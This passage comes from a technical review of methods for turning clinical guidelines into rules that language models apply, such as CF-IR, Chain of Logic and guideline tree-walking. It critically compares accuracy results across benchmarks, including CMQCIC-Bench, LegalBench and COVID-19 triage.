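Having the model decompose the rule itself would save the experts' time, but it lowered accuracy in the one-shot setting on CMQCIC-Bench. Models that did this averaged 71.31%, compared with 76.62% with chain-of-thought prompting and 77.73% with the expert-reviewed rules.

Scores differed by 6.4 points between the self-written and reviewed rules, but by only 1.1 points between the reviewed rules and chain-of-thought. The quality of the decomposition therefore mattered more than whether one was used, and a poor decomposition was worse than none. Some of the 6.4-point gap may come from consistency rather than expertise, because a model that decomposes a rule afresh for each patient can split it differently each time, while a reviewed rule stays the same.

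Deng and colleagues selected the relevant passages of the headache and prostate cancer guidelines by hand and gave them to a language model along with the JSON format. For back pain, they supplied a flowchart. The model processed long texts in segments, and the system merged the results into one tree. People then checked every tree against its guideline.

The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a node required or combined related assessments. It also did not always treat time requirements, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks, as separate conditions. Some feature names were slightly wrong. The researchers call these problems small and fixed them by changing the prompt, regenerating the tree or editing names by hand, but they don't say how many there were. A small error in a tree can have large effects. If the migraine node required three features instead of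 two, every patient with exactly two would go down the wrong branch.

The tests of CPGPrompt's accuracy might not reveal such an error, because another language model wrote the test patients from the finished trees. If a tree were wrong, its test patients would reflect the same error, and a model that followed the tree would still score well. Three clinicians did review ten of the patients for each guideline and found no major logical errors, which offers some protection. *MedGuideX* has a similar gap. Its pipeline compiles each tree into a Python function and checks the function against the tree, but this check can't detect a tree that misstates the guideline.

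Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert the diagnostic parts of NICE's pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines into rules. The model listed the medical terms, defined the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation. Because few clinicians read logic code, the three also saw a plain-English version of each rule. One recommendation, for example, is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over with weight loss and any of seven other symptoms. The plain-English version changed "any of" to "at least 1 and at most 7 of", which is clumsy but correct.

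The clinicians rated 54.8% of the stepwise lung cancer translations completely correct, compared with 58.2% when the model wrote the rules in a single step using the same worked examples. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only three reviewers the test was unlikely to detect a real one. The stepwise method left fewer recommendations untranslated. Results were better for pancreatic cancer, but the worked examples came from that guideline, so lung cancer is the fairer test. Without examples, the model produced no valid code.

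Most of the errors were omissions. The model might drop the word "urgent" or leave out what a patient needs surveillance for. An omission is harder to spot than an invention because the shortened rule still reads as complete, so a reviewer has to compare it with the original sentence. Order also caused trouble, as time had for Deng and colleagues. The model could not properly express a recommendation to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert review will remain necessary.

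Longer documents add the problem of joining the pieces. In *Guideline2Graph*, Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026) built a decision graph from an entire American prostate cancer guideline and compared it with one that human reviewers had prepared. Their system recovered 30 of the 32 steps in the reference graph and 49 of the 56 connections between them, but it also produced 22 connections that were not in the reference. Of two earlier methods run on the same underlying model, one recovered nine connections and the other recovered one. The new system is a big improvement, though it was tested on a single guideline. Each connection carries the condition for moving from one step to the next, and 22 of the 71 were wrong, so someone would have to check the whole graph before it could be used on patients.

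### Trees from published flowcharts

Many guidelines already contain decision trees as flowcharts. Li and colleagues used these for MedDM so that the branches came from the medical literature and not from a language model. They extracted around 100,000 images from about 5,000 textbooks, guidelines and consensus statements. They then used an image-recognition model to select the roughly 2,200 that looked like flowcharts. From these, five graduate students selected 1,202 that ran clearly from a disease or symptom to a diagnosis or treatment.

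Software detected the boxes and arrows in each chart and read the text. Eight graduate students each checked a share of the results, then swapped shares and checked again. To turn the charts into trees, the researchers gave each branch its own copy of any box that several branches led to. Where a chart looped back to an earlier question, they cut the loop and added a copy of that question at the end, so that an instruction to keep reassessing a patient no longer repeats indefinitely. Seven students checked the converted trees.

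The finished collection has 443 trees for diagnosis and 759 for treatment, covering more than 500 diseases. Coverage is uneven, with 249 trees for anaesthesiology and three for dermatology. The students' checks show that the trees match the flowcharts, but not that the flowcharts are correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may contain errors and outdated knowledge.

### Rules from a model's own knowledge

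A language model can also write rules without a guideline to work from, which is tempting when a disease is too new to have one. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) tested this against the Pandemic Intervention Monitoring System (PiMS), which two hospitals used to monitor patients with COVID-19. Senior clinicians had written its 41 rules, which sort a patient's latest symptoms and measurements into red (high risk), amber, green (low risk) or uncertain (data missing). The researchers ran the models' rules on data from 109 patients, for whom PiMS had assigned 3,277 triage levels, and counted how often the models' rules gave the same level as PiMS.

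The first prompts didn't name the variables that PiMS uses, and most of them produced rules about things like mask wearing, quarantine and testing capacity, which are relevant to managing a pandemic but not to triaging a patient. A prompt with a worked example from finance did better, but only 6 of its 20 rule sets used variables comparable to those in PiMS. Those six agreed with PiMS between 1.7% and 26.4% of the time.

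The researchers then listed the variables in the prompt and tested eight models with six kinds of prompt, ten times each. With the example-based prompt, GPT-3.5 now averaged 42.9% and GPT-4 45.5%. Much of that improvement probably came from the list, which contained part of the rule that clinicians had supplied. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average across the six prompts.

| Model | Lowest average agreement | Highest average agreement | Median number of rules (PiMS: 41) |
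|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.4% | 65.7% | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 43.2% | 53.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 58.2% | 4 |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 70.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.9% | 66.6% | 7 |
| o1-mini | 44.7% | 62.9% | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 36.3% | 81.7% | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.4% | 70.9% | 27 |

Grok-4 achieved the best result, 81.7%, with a sequence of prompts that asked for a clinical protocol, then monitoring rules, and finally code. The same sequence also worked best for four other models. Grok-4 did worst with a chain-of-thought prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet typically wrote several times as many rules as Grok-4 but did not match its best score, so writing more rules didn't guarantee closer agreement.

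The rule sets varied widely from one attempt to the next, which the averages don't show. With the same sequence of prompts and randomness set to its minimum, GPT-3.5 produced one rule set that agreed with PiMS 15% of the time and another that agreed 86% of the time. A hospital that generated only one draft could not know which kind it had. The researchers also found logical errors, including rules that overrode a correct amber with red and rules that failed to mark incomplete data as uncertain.

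Nurses reviewed the triage levels PiMS assigned and could override them, but the study compared the models' rules with the system's own levels. A rule set that disagreed with PiMS may therefore sometimes have been the better one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better rules. Sivasothy and colleagues recommend using a model's rules only as a first draft for clinicians to refine.

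### When the guideline changes

A rule set can become outdated when the guideline behind it changes. NICE published its guideline on recognising suspected cancer in 2015 and updated it in January and April 2026, a few months before Gupta and colleagues' paper came out. In 2026, Kilic and colleagues used a 2024 version of the prostate cancer guideline. All three guidelines used in CPGPrompt date from 2015. Using older guidelines does no harm when testing a method, but a clinic would need someone to find out what had changed since then.

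There can be many rules. Ye (2025), in *IMQC*, describes a platform in Shanghai that has processed 1,245 hospital quality indicators with an accuracy of 93.31%. Ye estimates that it saves about 3.42 million yuan a month in staff costs compared with traditional reporting, but the estimate doesn't show the cost of maintaining the indicators separately. Reviewing each indicator for one hour a year would take one expert nearly eight months.

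The form of a rule affects how much work an update takes. If the migraine criteria changed from two features to three, someone could edit one number in the JSON version but would have to rewrite the formula. In MedDM, someone changing a step that several branches share has to change every copy. A model fine-tuned on the old rules may need retraining.

Language models could speed up updates by drafting the new rules, but neither Gupta and colleagues nor Sivasothy and colleagues measured how much time this saves once clinicians have corrected the drafts. Regenerating a whole rule set after each guideline revision looks risky because GPT-3.5's rule sets varied so much between identical attempts. A new draft could change rules that the revision never touched, so clinicians would have to review the whole set again. Editing only the affected rules is probably safer, but this requires labeling each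 rule with the recommendation and guideline version it came from.

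## Applying the rule within a single prompt

Once a rule is fully written out, it can go into a single prompt with the patient's record and the order of the steps. The model then finds the facts, tests the conditions and reaches a conclusion in one response. Nothing outside the model enforces the steps, so only an experiment can show whether specifying them helps.

### A method from law

Lawyers learn to work through a problem by naming the issue, finding the rule, applying the rule to the facts and drawing a conclusion. Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, turned this habit into a prompt. It contains one worked example, and the model has to copy the example's six steps for a new case:

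1. Label the rule, the facts and the question.
2. Split the rule into its elements and give each one a letter.
3. Write the logical expression that joins the letters.
4. Turn each element into a question and answer it, with a reason.
5. Put the answers into the expression in place of the letters.
6. Work out whether the whole expression is true.

One test case concerns Dustin, who lives in Arizona and repairs computers in several states. On the way to a job in Washington he has a car crash in Oregon, and the other driver sues him there. An Oregon court has authority over him if he lives in Oregon (A), or if he has sufficient contacts with the state (B) and the claim arises out of those contacts (C). In symbols, that is

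$$A \lor (B \land C).$$

With Chain of Logic, GPT-3.5 found A false and B and C true, so it correctly answered yes. With CoT prompting it answered no, because it treated the crash as unrelated to the repair business. Both answers follow logically from the model's judgement on C, so the expression didn't correct a logical error here, but it did put the disputed judgement on its own line, where a lawyer could find it. In another response, GPT-4, with a different prompt, made the kind of mistake the expression is meant to prevent. It found that the defendant lived in the state, which is enough by itself, but still reached the wrong conclusion.

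Servantez and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rules these tasks involve.

| Model | Zero-shot, no reasoning instruction | One-shot CoT | One-shot Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 74.2% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
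| Mistral (7 billion) | 60.8% | 46.4% | 63.1% |
| Average | 75.4% | 69.4% | 79.3% |

This is a fairly clean test of whether a model can apply a rule, because every prompt contained the rule being tested. The worked examples used a different rule, so they could not show how to apply the tested one.

The gain of almost 10 points over CoT overstates the improvement, because all four models did worse with the CoT example than with no example. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the average gain is 3.9 points, and most of that is due to GPT-3.5.

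Chain of Logic helped most where the model had to add numbers. One rule it had to apply lets a federal court hear certain disputes only if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. On one set of cases in which GPT-3.5 had to add up several claims, Chain of Logic beat the zero-shot prompt by 36 points. On the hardest set, with two people suing two others, GPT-3.5 with Chain of Logic was still right only 61.7% of the time. Many clinical scores also add up points, so Chain of Logic might help there too.

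The researchers also removed one step at a time. Removing the separate questions (step 4) lowered the score by 49.3 points, and removing the labels (step 1) lowered it by 25.9. Removing either of the last two steps had a smaller effect, 5.5 and 3.7 points respectively. These figures are best treated as rough, because the test reportedly used 50 cases. Each case would then be worth 2 points, so a change of 3.7 or 25.9 points would be impossible.

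The legal problems are much tidier than a medical record. Their facts fill a few sentences, and LegalBench simplifies the rules so that each case has one right answer. The models also divided the rules into parts on their own, which worked on the legal problems but lowered accuracy on Chinese quality indicators, as the previous section described.

### Facts first, then rules

Yu and colleagues developed the closest medical equivalent, Clinical Facts-based Inferential Rule reasoning (CF-IR). Each prompt contains the patient's note and the reviewed rules and fill-in-the-blank facts described in the previous section. The rules appear in both words and symbols.

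The model first fills in each blank, quoting the part of the note that supports the value. The prompt includes instructions to make no assumptions and to write "Not Sure" if the note does not contain the fact. The model then applies each rule to the completed facts and combines the results into an answer. The numbered answer about the haemorrhage patient in the first section follows this pattern.

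The stages are separate because they require different abilities. Filling in the blanks takes reading and medical knowledge, for example to recognise a drug combination under another name, while applying the rules is mostly comparison and logic. A model that does both at once may settle on an answer after finding the first fact that fits.

Yu and colleagues give an example of this mistake. A procedure to open a blocked heart artery counts as successful if both the remaining narrowing is below 20% after a stent and blood flow has returned to normal (TIMI grade 3). One patient had no significant narrowing left, but the flow was only grade 2. The model noted the absence of narrowing and answered that the procedure had succeeded.

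### The test on 785 patient notes

The 785 notes in CMQCIC-Bench come from a website where Chinese doctors share cases, and its 76 indicators span 30 diseases. For each note, the model has to decide whether the patient meets the indicator, which requires between 1 and 13 clinical facts (3.6 on average). GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and annotators checked them with guidance from medical experts.

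The researchers tested 14 general models and six with extra medical training. None of the 20 was newer than early 2025. In the one-shot setting, the prompt also contained a worked example for the same indicator, taken from outside the benchmark.

On average, CF-IR was very slightly more accurate than CoT. Accuracy rose from 69.41% to 69.71% zero-shot and from 76.62% to 77.73% one-shot. The paper describes these as improvements of 0.43% and 1.45%, which are relative gains:

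$$\frac{69.71 - 69.41}{69.41} = 0.43\%, \qquad \frac{77.73 - 76.62}{76.62} = 1.45\%.$$

The gains are 0.30 percentage points zero-shot and 1.11 one-shot. For a typical model, that means about 2 and 9 more correct notes out of 785.

The worked example mattered far more than the choice of method. It added 7.2 points to CoT and 8.0 to CF-IR.

CoT was at least a respectable baseline on this task, so a prompt that beats it has outperformed more than a weak alternative. A plainer prompt, which asked for supporting information from the note but not for step-by-step reasoning, averaged 63.84%, so the CoT instruction added 5.6 points. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on 87 clinical text tasks, where CoT usually lowered scores. The difference makes sense if CoT mainly helps with logic, because applying an indicator involves more logic than finding a drug name in a note.

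### Which models gained

The small average conceals large gains and losses. The model-by-model scores in the paper give these group averages:

| Models | Zero-shot, CoT to CF-IR | Models that gained | One-shot, CoT to CF-IR | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters or more | 80.8% to 85.0% (+4.2) | 8 of 9 | 87.3% to 90.7% (+3.4) | 9 of 9 |
| General, smaller | 64.2% to 61.4% (−2.8) | 0 of 5 | 72.5% to 71.1% (−1.4) | 2 of 5 |
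| Medical, all sizes | 56.6% to 53.7% (−2.9) | 1 of 6 | 64.0% to 63.8% (−0.2) | 3 of 6 |
| All | 69.4% to 69.7% (+0.3) | 9 of 20 | 76.6% to 77.7% (+1.1) | 14 of 20 |

(The top row includes GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published.)

With zero-shot prompting, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 63.1% to 78.3%, which lifts the average gain for the larger general models from 2.8 points to 4.2. The one-shot gains are much more even. Seven of the nine models gained between 2.4 and 5.0 points, and the smallest gain was 0.4.

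Some of the weaker models could hardly do the task. The reference answer is always True or False, so always giving the more common of the two would score at least 50%. HuatuoGPT2-14B, a medical model, scored 46.4% with zero-shot CF-IR and 43.3% with an example. It probably isn't following the instructions, so its scores are little evidence of whether rules help a model that can follow them. Yu and colleagues describe the HuatuoGPT2 models as weak at following instructions and note that they were trained mainly to answer questions. Including such models in the average understates how useful CF-IR is for anyone choosing a capable model.

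Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Apollo-72B, a medical model with 72 billion parameters, lost 3.6 points zero-shot and gained only 0.3 one-shot, while the general model Qwen2.5-72B gained 5.2 and 4.6 points. With CF-IR and one example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 95.5%, the highest in the study and about the same as the 95.0% reported for humans.

On the four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters or more, CF-IR used slightly less computing time than CoT when the prompt had no example (zero-shot) and about 18% to 25% more when it included one.

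### How much could be chance

An accuracy of 85% on 785 notes has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be 2.5 points higher or lower. Both prompts were tested on the same notes, which makes the comparison more precise if they tend to fail on the same ones. The paper doesn't report how often both prompts failed on the same note.

Qwen2.5-32B rose from 89.8% to 94.8% in the one-shot setting. The standard error of this gain would be largest if the model got no note wrong under both prompts. In that case, the prompts would differ on 15.4% of the notes, and the standard error would be 1.4 points. The gain of 5.0 points is over three times as large, so chance variation in the notes is an unlikely explanation. Chance could explain Llama 3.1-70B's zero-shot loss of 0.4 points, which is only three notes.

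The larger source of uncertainty in the average over all models is variation between models. Treating the 20 models as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the average gain of about −2.1 to +2.7 points zero-shot and −1.2 to +3.4 one-shot, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. For the nine larger general models, the intervals are about +0.5 to +7.8 points zero-shot and +2.3 to +4.6 one-shot.

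These intervals are probably too narrow. Seven of the 20 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so they are likely to succeed and fail together. Each indicator has only about ten notes, and one badly worded rule could distort the results for all ten. The 7-billion-parameter cutoff was also chosen after looking at the results, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups. Still, nine gains out of nine in the one-shot setting is hard to dismiss.

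### Better logic, worse reading

Yu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model compare each wrong answer with the reference explanation and classify the answer by its first mistake. A fact error is a mistake in reading or interpreting the note, and a reasoning error is a mistake in applying the rule. People checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with 87% of them.

Zero-shot, reasoning errors fell from 11% of all answers with CoT to 7% with CF-IR, but fact errors rose from 19% to 23%. The two changes almost cancelled out. The paper's appendix lists the errors for each model, and grouping them as before shows where the extra fact errors came from:

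| Models | Setting | Fact errors, CoT to CF-IR | Reasoning errors, CoT to CF-IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 larger general models | Zero-shot | 13% to 13% | 6% to 2% |
| 11 other models | Zero-shot | 24% to 32% | 16% to 9% |
| 9 larger general models | One-shot | 9% to 8% | 3% to 1% |
| 11 other models | One-shot | 22% to 24% | 9% to 9% |

In the larger general models, CF-IR removed about two thirds of the zero-shot reasoning errors but did not change the number of fact errors. The other models also made fewer reasoning errors, but they misread the notes so much more often that they performed worse overall.

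One possible cause is the instruction to make no assumptions, which the CoT prompt lacks. Yu and colleagues describe a patient with Parkinson's disease whose note records falling scores on two depression questionnaires, the HAMD and the BDI. Asked whether the patient had been screened for anxiety and depression, the model replied that the note did not clearly mention screening and marked both facts "Not Sure". A model has to know what the HAMD is to infer screening from the scores, and a strict instruction against assumptions may keep it from using that knowledge.

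The error-counting method may also exaggerate the shift. CF-IR makes the model write all its facts before it applies any rule, so a wrong fact always comes first and the answer counts as a fact error. A free-form CoT answer can state facts in any order and leave some out, so the same misunderstanding might count as a reasoning error with CoT and a fact error with CF-IR.

Yu and colleagues also tested the second stage alone by giving models the correct facts and asking them only to apply the rules. With rules in plain language, Qwen2.5-7B was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% when it also had to read the note. Correct facts made much less difference for Qwen2.5-72B (93.6% versus 92.7%). Even this model got about one case in 16 wrong when given the correct facts, so ordinary program code could do somewhat better at this stage.

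### The two prompts contained different rules

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the two prompts used different versions of the rule. According to the paper's appendix, the CoT prompt contained the indicator's original rule, while the CF-IR prompt contained a version that GPT-4o had expanded and experts had reviewed. The prompts also differed in the procedure for applying the rule, so we cannot tell from the scores how much each difference affected the results.

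For the haemorrhage indicator, the CoT prompt used "better than" and the CF-IR prompt used "≥", so the two prompts could lead to different answers for a patient whose coma score stayed the same.

The reference answers may make this worse. GPT-4o produced them by extracting facts and reasoning over those facts step by step. The reference explanation printed in the paper applies numbered rules like those in the CF-IR prompt and concludes that the patient's discharge score is "equal to or better than" the admission score. If the other references also follow the reviewed rules, CoT would lose marks whenever the original wording led to a different answer, even if its reasoning was sound.

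Content could easily account for a gain of 3 or 4 points, since it made a much larger difference in the studies by Krohn-Grimberghe and by Lu and colleagues.

A little evidence suggests that the steps also help. In the one-shot setting, the CoT prompt included a worked example for the same indicator, which could show the model how to treat an unchanged or missing score. This should have made up for some of the missing content, yet the larger general models still gained 3.4 points from CF-IR. However, models that expanded the rules themselves scored low, which suggests that the steps help little without a good rule.

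Settling this would require giving the CoT prompt the reviewed rules and fact definitions too. If its accuracy then matched CF-IR's, the experts' rewriting of the indicators would explain CF-IR's advantage. A hospital might still prefer the fixed format because it is easier to audit, but it wouldn't need that format for accuracy.

### Notes from real hospitals

The benchmark's notes are summaries that doctors chose to publish, so the researchers also collected 314 notes from leading Chinese hospitals, covering 42 indicators. These notes are longer, and models score much lower on them. With zero-shot CoT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.8% on the public notes and 67.8% on the hospital notes. CF-IR raised the hospital score to 69.4%, or about five more correct answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell from 60.2% to 58.0%, so the larger model was again the one that benefited.

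The researchers also used the hospital notes to test the small model they had trained on decomposed examples. Its score rose to 71.7% with CF-IR, but also by 8.3 points, to 68.5%, with CoT, so the training probably taught it more than the format of those examples.

### Symbols without a reviewed rule

Another way to isolate procedure is to give both prompts the same text but ask for more formal reasoning in one of them. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025) designed a prompt of this kind, QuaSAR (Quasi-Symbolic Abstract Reasoning), as a compromise between ordinary CoT and a full translation into logic. The model names the relevant variables and conditions, restates the problem in a mix of words and symbols, solves it in that form, and gives the answer.

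On general mathematics, science and reading tests, GPT-4o scored 2 to 7 points higher with QuaSAR than with CoT. Smaller models had mixed results. For example, Llama-3-8B lost 3.2 points on school maths problems and gained 1.0 on another set.

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, then compared the two on clinical text. Their main test set, NLI4CT, has 500 statements about clinical trials, and the model decides whether the trial report supports or contradicts each one. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 80.0% with free-form CoT, 75.9% with QuaSAR and 64.3% when it answered directly.

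CoT and QuaSAR prompts scored almost the same on two further sets of 400 cases each. On sentences from hospital notes, both scored 79.9%. In the other set, the model had to decide whether a patient could enter a trial, which is the closest of the three tasks to applying a written clinical rule. It scored 69.2% with CoT and 69.0% with QuaSAR.

An example from the paper suggests why symbols may add so little. A trial admits patients whose blood level of 25OHD is below 40 ng/ml, and the statement is that the trial excludes patients with vitamin D deficiency. Seeing the contradiction requires knowing that 25OHD is a measure of vitamin D and that a low level means deficiency. Defining a predicate called "excluded" doesn't supply this knowledge, and the logic is trivial once the model has it.

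GPT-4o-mini scored lower with QuaSAR's formal layout on statements that involved comparing figures (79.7% versus 82.4%) and on those that required a calculation (76.7% versus 81.0%). There were only 148 and 95 such statements, respectively, so these differences are too small to show that QuaSAR does harm.

The prompts also led to different kinds of mistakes. With QuaSAR, GPT-4o-mini was more often right when it labelled a statement as supported by a report (precision of 83.2% versus 77.6%), but it missed more of the supported statements (recall of 72.7% versus 81.5%). If the same pattern held in trial recruitment, a model given a formal prompt would wrongly admit fewer patients but overlook more suitable ones. This tradeoff might be worthwhile in a dangerous trial but not in one that struggles to recruit.

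Four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, all did worse on NLI4CT with QuaSAR than with CoT. Much of the problem was formatting, as 12% to 25% of their QuaSAR responses did not end in a valid answer, compared with at most 5% for CoT. After training on 500 examples of each method, the models gave valid answers nearly every time, and the average accuracy gap shrank from about 7 points to 4. Small models also lost accuracy with zero-shot CF-IR. Formatting problems may have affected Yu and colleagues' test too, although they classified nearly all errors as fact or reasoning errors.

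Jullien and colleagues report that the choice of prompt explains 44% of the variation in F1 after accounting for the model and its training. The five prompts in the analysis include direct answering. CoT had the highest average score and QuaSAR came fourth, so the 44% figure is not evidence that structured prompts work better.

### General tests of rule-following

Research outside medicine tests some abilities that applying a quality indicator does not require, such as finding the right rule. The prompt in CMQCIC-Bench contains the one rule that applies, whereas a doctor with a whole guideline has to find it first.

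*Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RuleBench, which varies how many rules a model receives. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on tasks involving family relationships, criminal charges, toxic text, science, mathematics and common sense. Giving a model only the relevant rule usually improved its answers considerably, but adding irrelevant rules reduced the benefit. On the family relationship tasks, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 95.5% with only the relevant rule and 63.8% with two other rules added.

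Adding CoT examples did not help most models apply the rules. Sun and colleagues suggest that CoT goes straight from the question to an answer, whereas the model should first check whether each rule applies. This is a plausible argument for prescribing the steps, but they did not test such a prompt. They also found that most models did better with rules in plain language than in formal logic. This gap was often larger than the one on the Chinese indicators, which was negligible. With 31 rules in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 59.0% of the family puzzles when the rules were in plain language and 43.1% when they were in formal logic.

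The most worrying result for medicine is that GPT-4o often failed to follow rules that contradicted what it had learned. The researchers replaced the conclusion of each rule with a wrong one and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the altered rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 8.2% at classifying toxic text and from 81.2% to 37.5% on the family puzzles. So when GPT-4o scored well with a true rule, it may often have been relying on what it already knew.

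Clinical rules contain local conventions and arbitrary cut-offs, such as counting an unchanged coma score as a success, though they rarely state falsehoods. A hospital might also use a stricter threshold than the textbooks, or a new guideline might reverse an old one. In these cases, a model that falls back on general knowledge will give a sensible answer that doesn't follow the rule. It would be easy to run a clinical version of this experiment by changing the thresholds in the rules and checking whether the model's answers change too.

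Longer rules are also harder. *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT models and people to judge whether everyday rules with one to four conditions were valid. Both did worse as the number of conditions grew, and the models fell further behind people. The models in these two studies are now old, but scores on newer, harder tests are still far from perfect. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) reported a best score of 44.4% on the difficult cases in one of its sets of American legal problems. In *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, August 2026), the best of 11 models earned about half of the available marks on scenarios that combine several complex rules. These problems are probably much harder than a typical quality indicator, so the scores don't show how well current models would do on one.

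A model can also reach the correct answer while applying a rule badly. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, describe two responses that correctly reject an insurance-style claim. One rejects it for missing a deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. Only the second response's reasoning would give the right answer for a similar claim that the policy did cover.

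The researchers measured how common this is by collecting free-form reasoning from six open models on policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transfers. They checked whether each response used the required rules, judged every condition, had evidence for its judgements and combined them properly. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers failed at least one check. The figure was 24.8% for the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 76.7% for the least accurate.

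In a manual review of 360 responses, the automatic checker recognised only 78.5% of those that reviewers considered complete, so the true rate of incomplete reasoning is probably lower than measured. But the pattern matches the clinical errors. When Zhao and colleagues ignored mistakes in combining the conditions, the average failure rate fell only from 40.2% to 35.7%. Most of the incomplete answers had already failed on a single rule, condition or piece of evidence.

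## Walking a guideline tree one question at a time

A program can store the guideline tree and give the model only one question at a time. This prevents the model from skipping steps, or from selecting a treatment first and then choosing answers that lead to it, because it is never given the rest of the tree.

### The algorithm

The program starts at the top of the tree and repeats four steps:

1. Send the model the patient's record and the question at the current node.
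2. Reduce the reply to a yes or a no.
3. Add the question and the answer to a log.
4. Follow the matching branch. If it ends in an action, return that action and stop. Otherwise, move to the next node.

Suppose a patient's headaches come with nausea and interfere with work, but light doesn't bother the patient. With the two headache nodes described earlier, the log might look like this:

| Question to the model | Answer | What the program does |
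|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a thunderclap headache? | No | Moves to the migraine node |
| Is there nausea during attacks? | Yes | Counts 1 |
| Is there sensitivity to light during attacks? | No | Still counts 1 |
| Do attacks interfere with activities? | Yes | Counts 2, which is enough: manage as migraine |

When criteria need counting, CPGPrompt, the system built by Deng and colleagues, prompts the model about each one separately. The program then counts the answers, so the model can't miscount.

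In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, Oniani, Wu and colleagues (2024) described an earlier version that calls the model twice at every node. In the first call, the model answers the question in its own words, guided by a few worked examples. In the second, it receives its own answer and has to reduce it to "YES" or "NO". The program stops with an error if it gets anything else. The tree therefore fixes the order of the questions, but the model can still reason freely about each one. The second call makes the process slower, since a path with seven questions takes 14 calls.

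A clinician can use the log to find the question where a decision went wrong, but the log may not show why the model answered as it did.

### How small errors add up

If the model answers the $i$-th question correctly with probability $p_i$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every question on a path right is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

If mistakes are independent, a model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time has a $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$ chance of getting through ten questions without a mistake. It would go wrong somewhere on the path for about one patient in four. To get 95% of patients through without a mistake, it would need to be right 99.5% of the time on each question.

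The real figure may be better than this. Errors tend to cluster in confusing records, which leaves more of the other patients with no errors. Different branches can also lead to the same action. In the headache tree, a model that mistakes acute glaucoma for a thunderclap headache still sends the patient to the emergency department.

The direction of the model's errors also matters. In CPGPrompt's trees every "yes" leads to an action, so one false "yes" near the top ends the walk before the remaining questions are asked. After a false "no" the walk continues, and a later question may still catch the problem. Guidelines usually put the most urgent conditions first, so a false "yes" at the top tends to send a patient to hospital unnecessarily. If a guideline opened with 20 warning signs and the model ruled out each one with 97% accuracy, only 54% of patients with none of them would get past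 all 20.

Counting nodes are less sensitive to single errors, but only in clear cases. If each question is answered correctly 97% of the time, a patient with all three migraine features gets the right result 99.7% of the time, because one mistake still leaves two features. A patient with exactly two features gets the right result 94.3% of the time.

### Thirty-nine patients with COVID-19

Oniani and colleagues tested their method on American guidelines for treating COVID-19 outside hospital, which they revised slightly with advice from physicians. The resulting tree had 13 paths to eight recommendations. For each path they wrote an easy, a medium and a hard patient description, 39 in all. The easy ones reused the guideline's phrases, the medium ones used synonyms, and the hard ones added subtle or irrelevant details. One hard description conveys normal liver function with the statement that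 the patient looks after her liver "and her liver thanks her for that". Another describes a young man who has a blood disorder and kidney disease and takes a drug that interacts with the antiviral Paxlovid, but who tested negative for COVID-19. Because of the negative test, the first question in the tree leads directly to the correct recommendation, vaccination.

The table shows F-scores averaged over four runs.

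| Model | No guideline | Guideline as program code in the prompt | Guideline as if-else text in the prompt | Program walks the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The paper calls the if-else method "chain-of-thought", but the method prescribes seven steps in a fixed order, so it counts as rule-following as this report uses the term. The study therefore compares ways of following a rule and doesn't test a model that has the guideline and reasons about it freely.

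For GPT-4, putting the guideline in the prompt as if-else text raised the score by 0.50, and having a program walk the tree added another 0.03, or roughly one patient. The gains were 0.43 and 0.16 for GPT-3.5, and 0.57 and 0.13 for PaLM 2. Most of the improvement in these three models came from adding the guideline, and the two weaker models gained more than GPT-4 from having a program walk the tree.

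The first of these gains isn't due only to the content of the rules, because the if-else prompt also contained prescribed steps and five worked examples, which the baseline lacked. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because many of the correct answers were specific to this guideline, down to the dose of each drug. PaLM 2's score of 0.01 suggests it hardly ever produced an answer in the expected form. The gain from walking the tree is easier to interpret because both methods used the guideline and worked examples, but it is a rough estimate from 39 patients.

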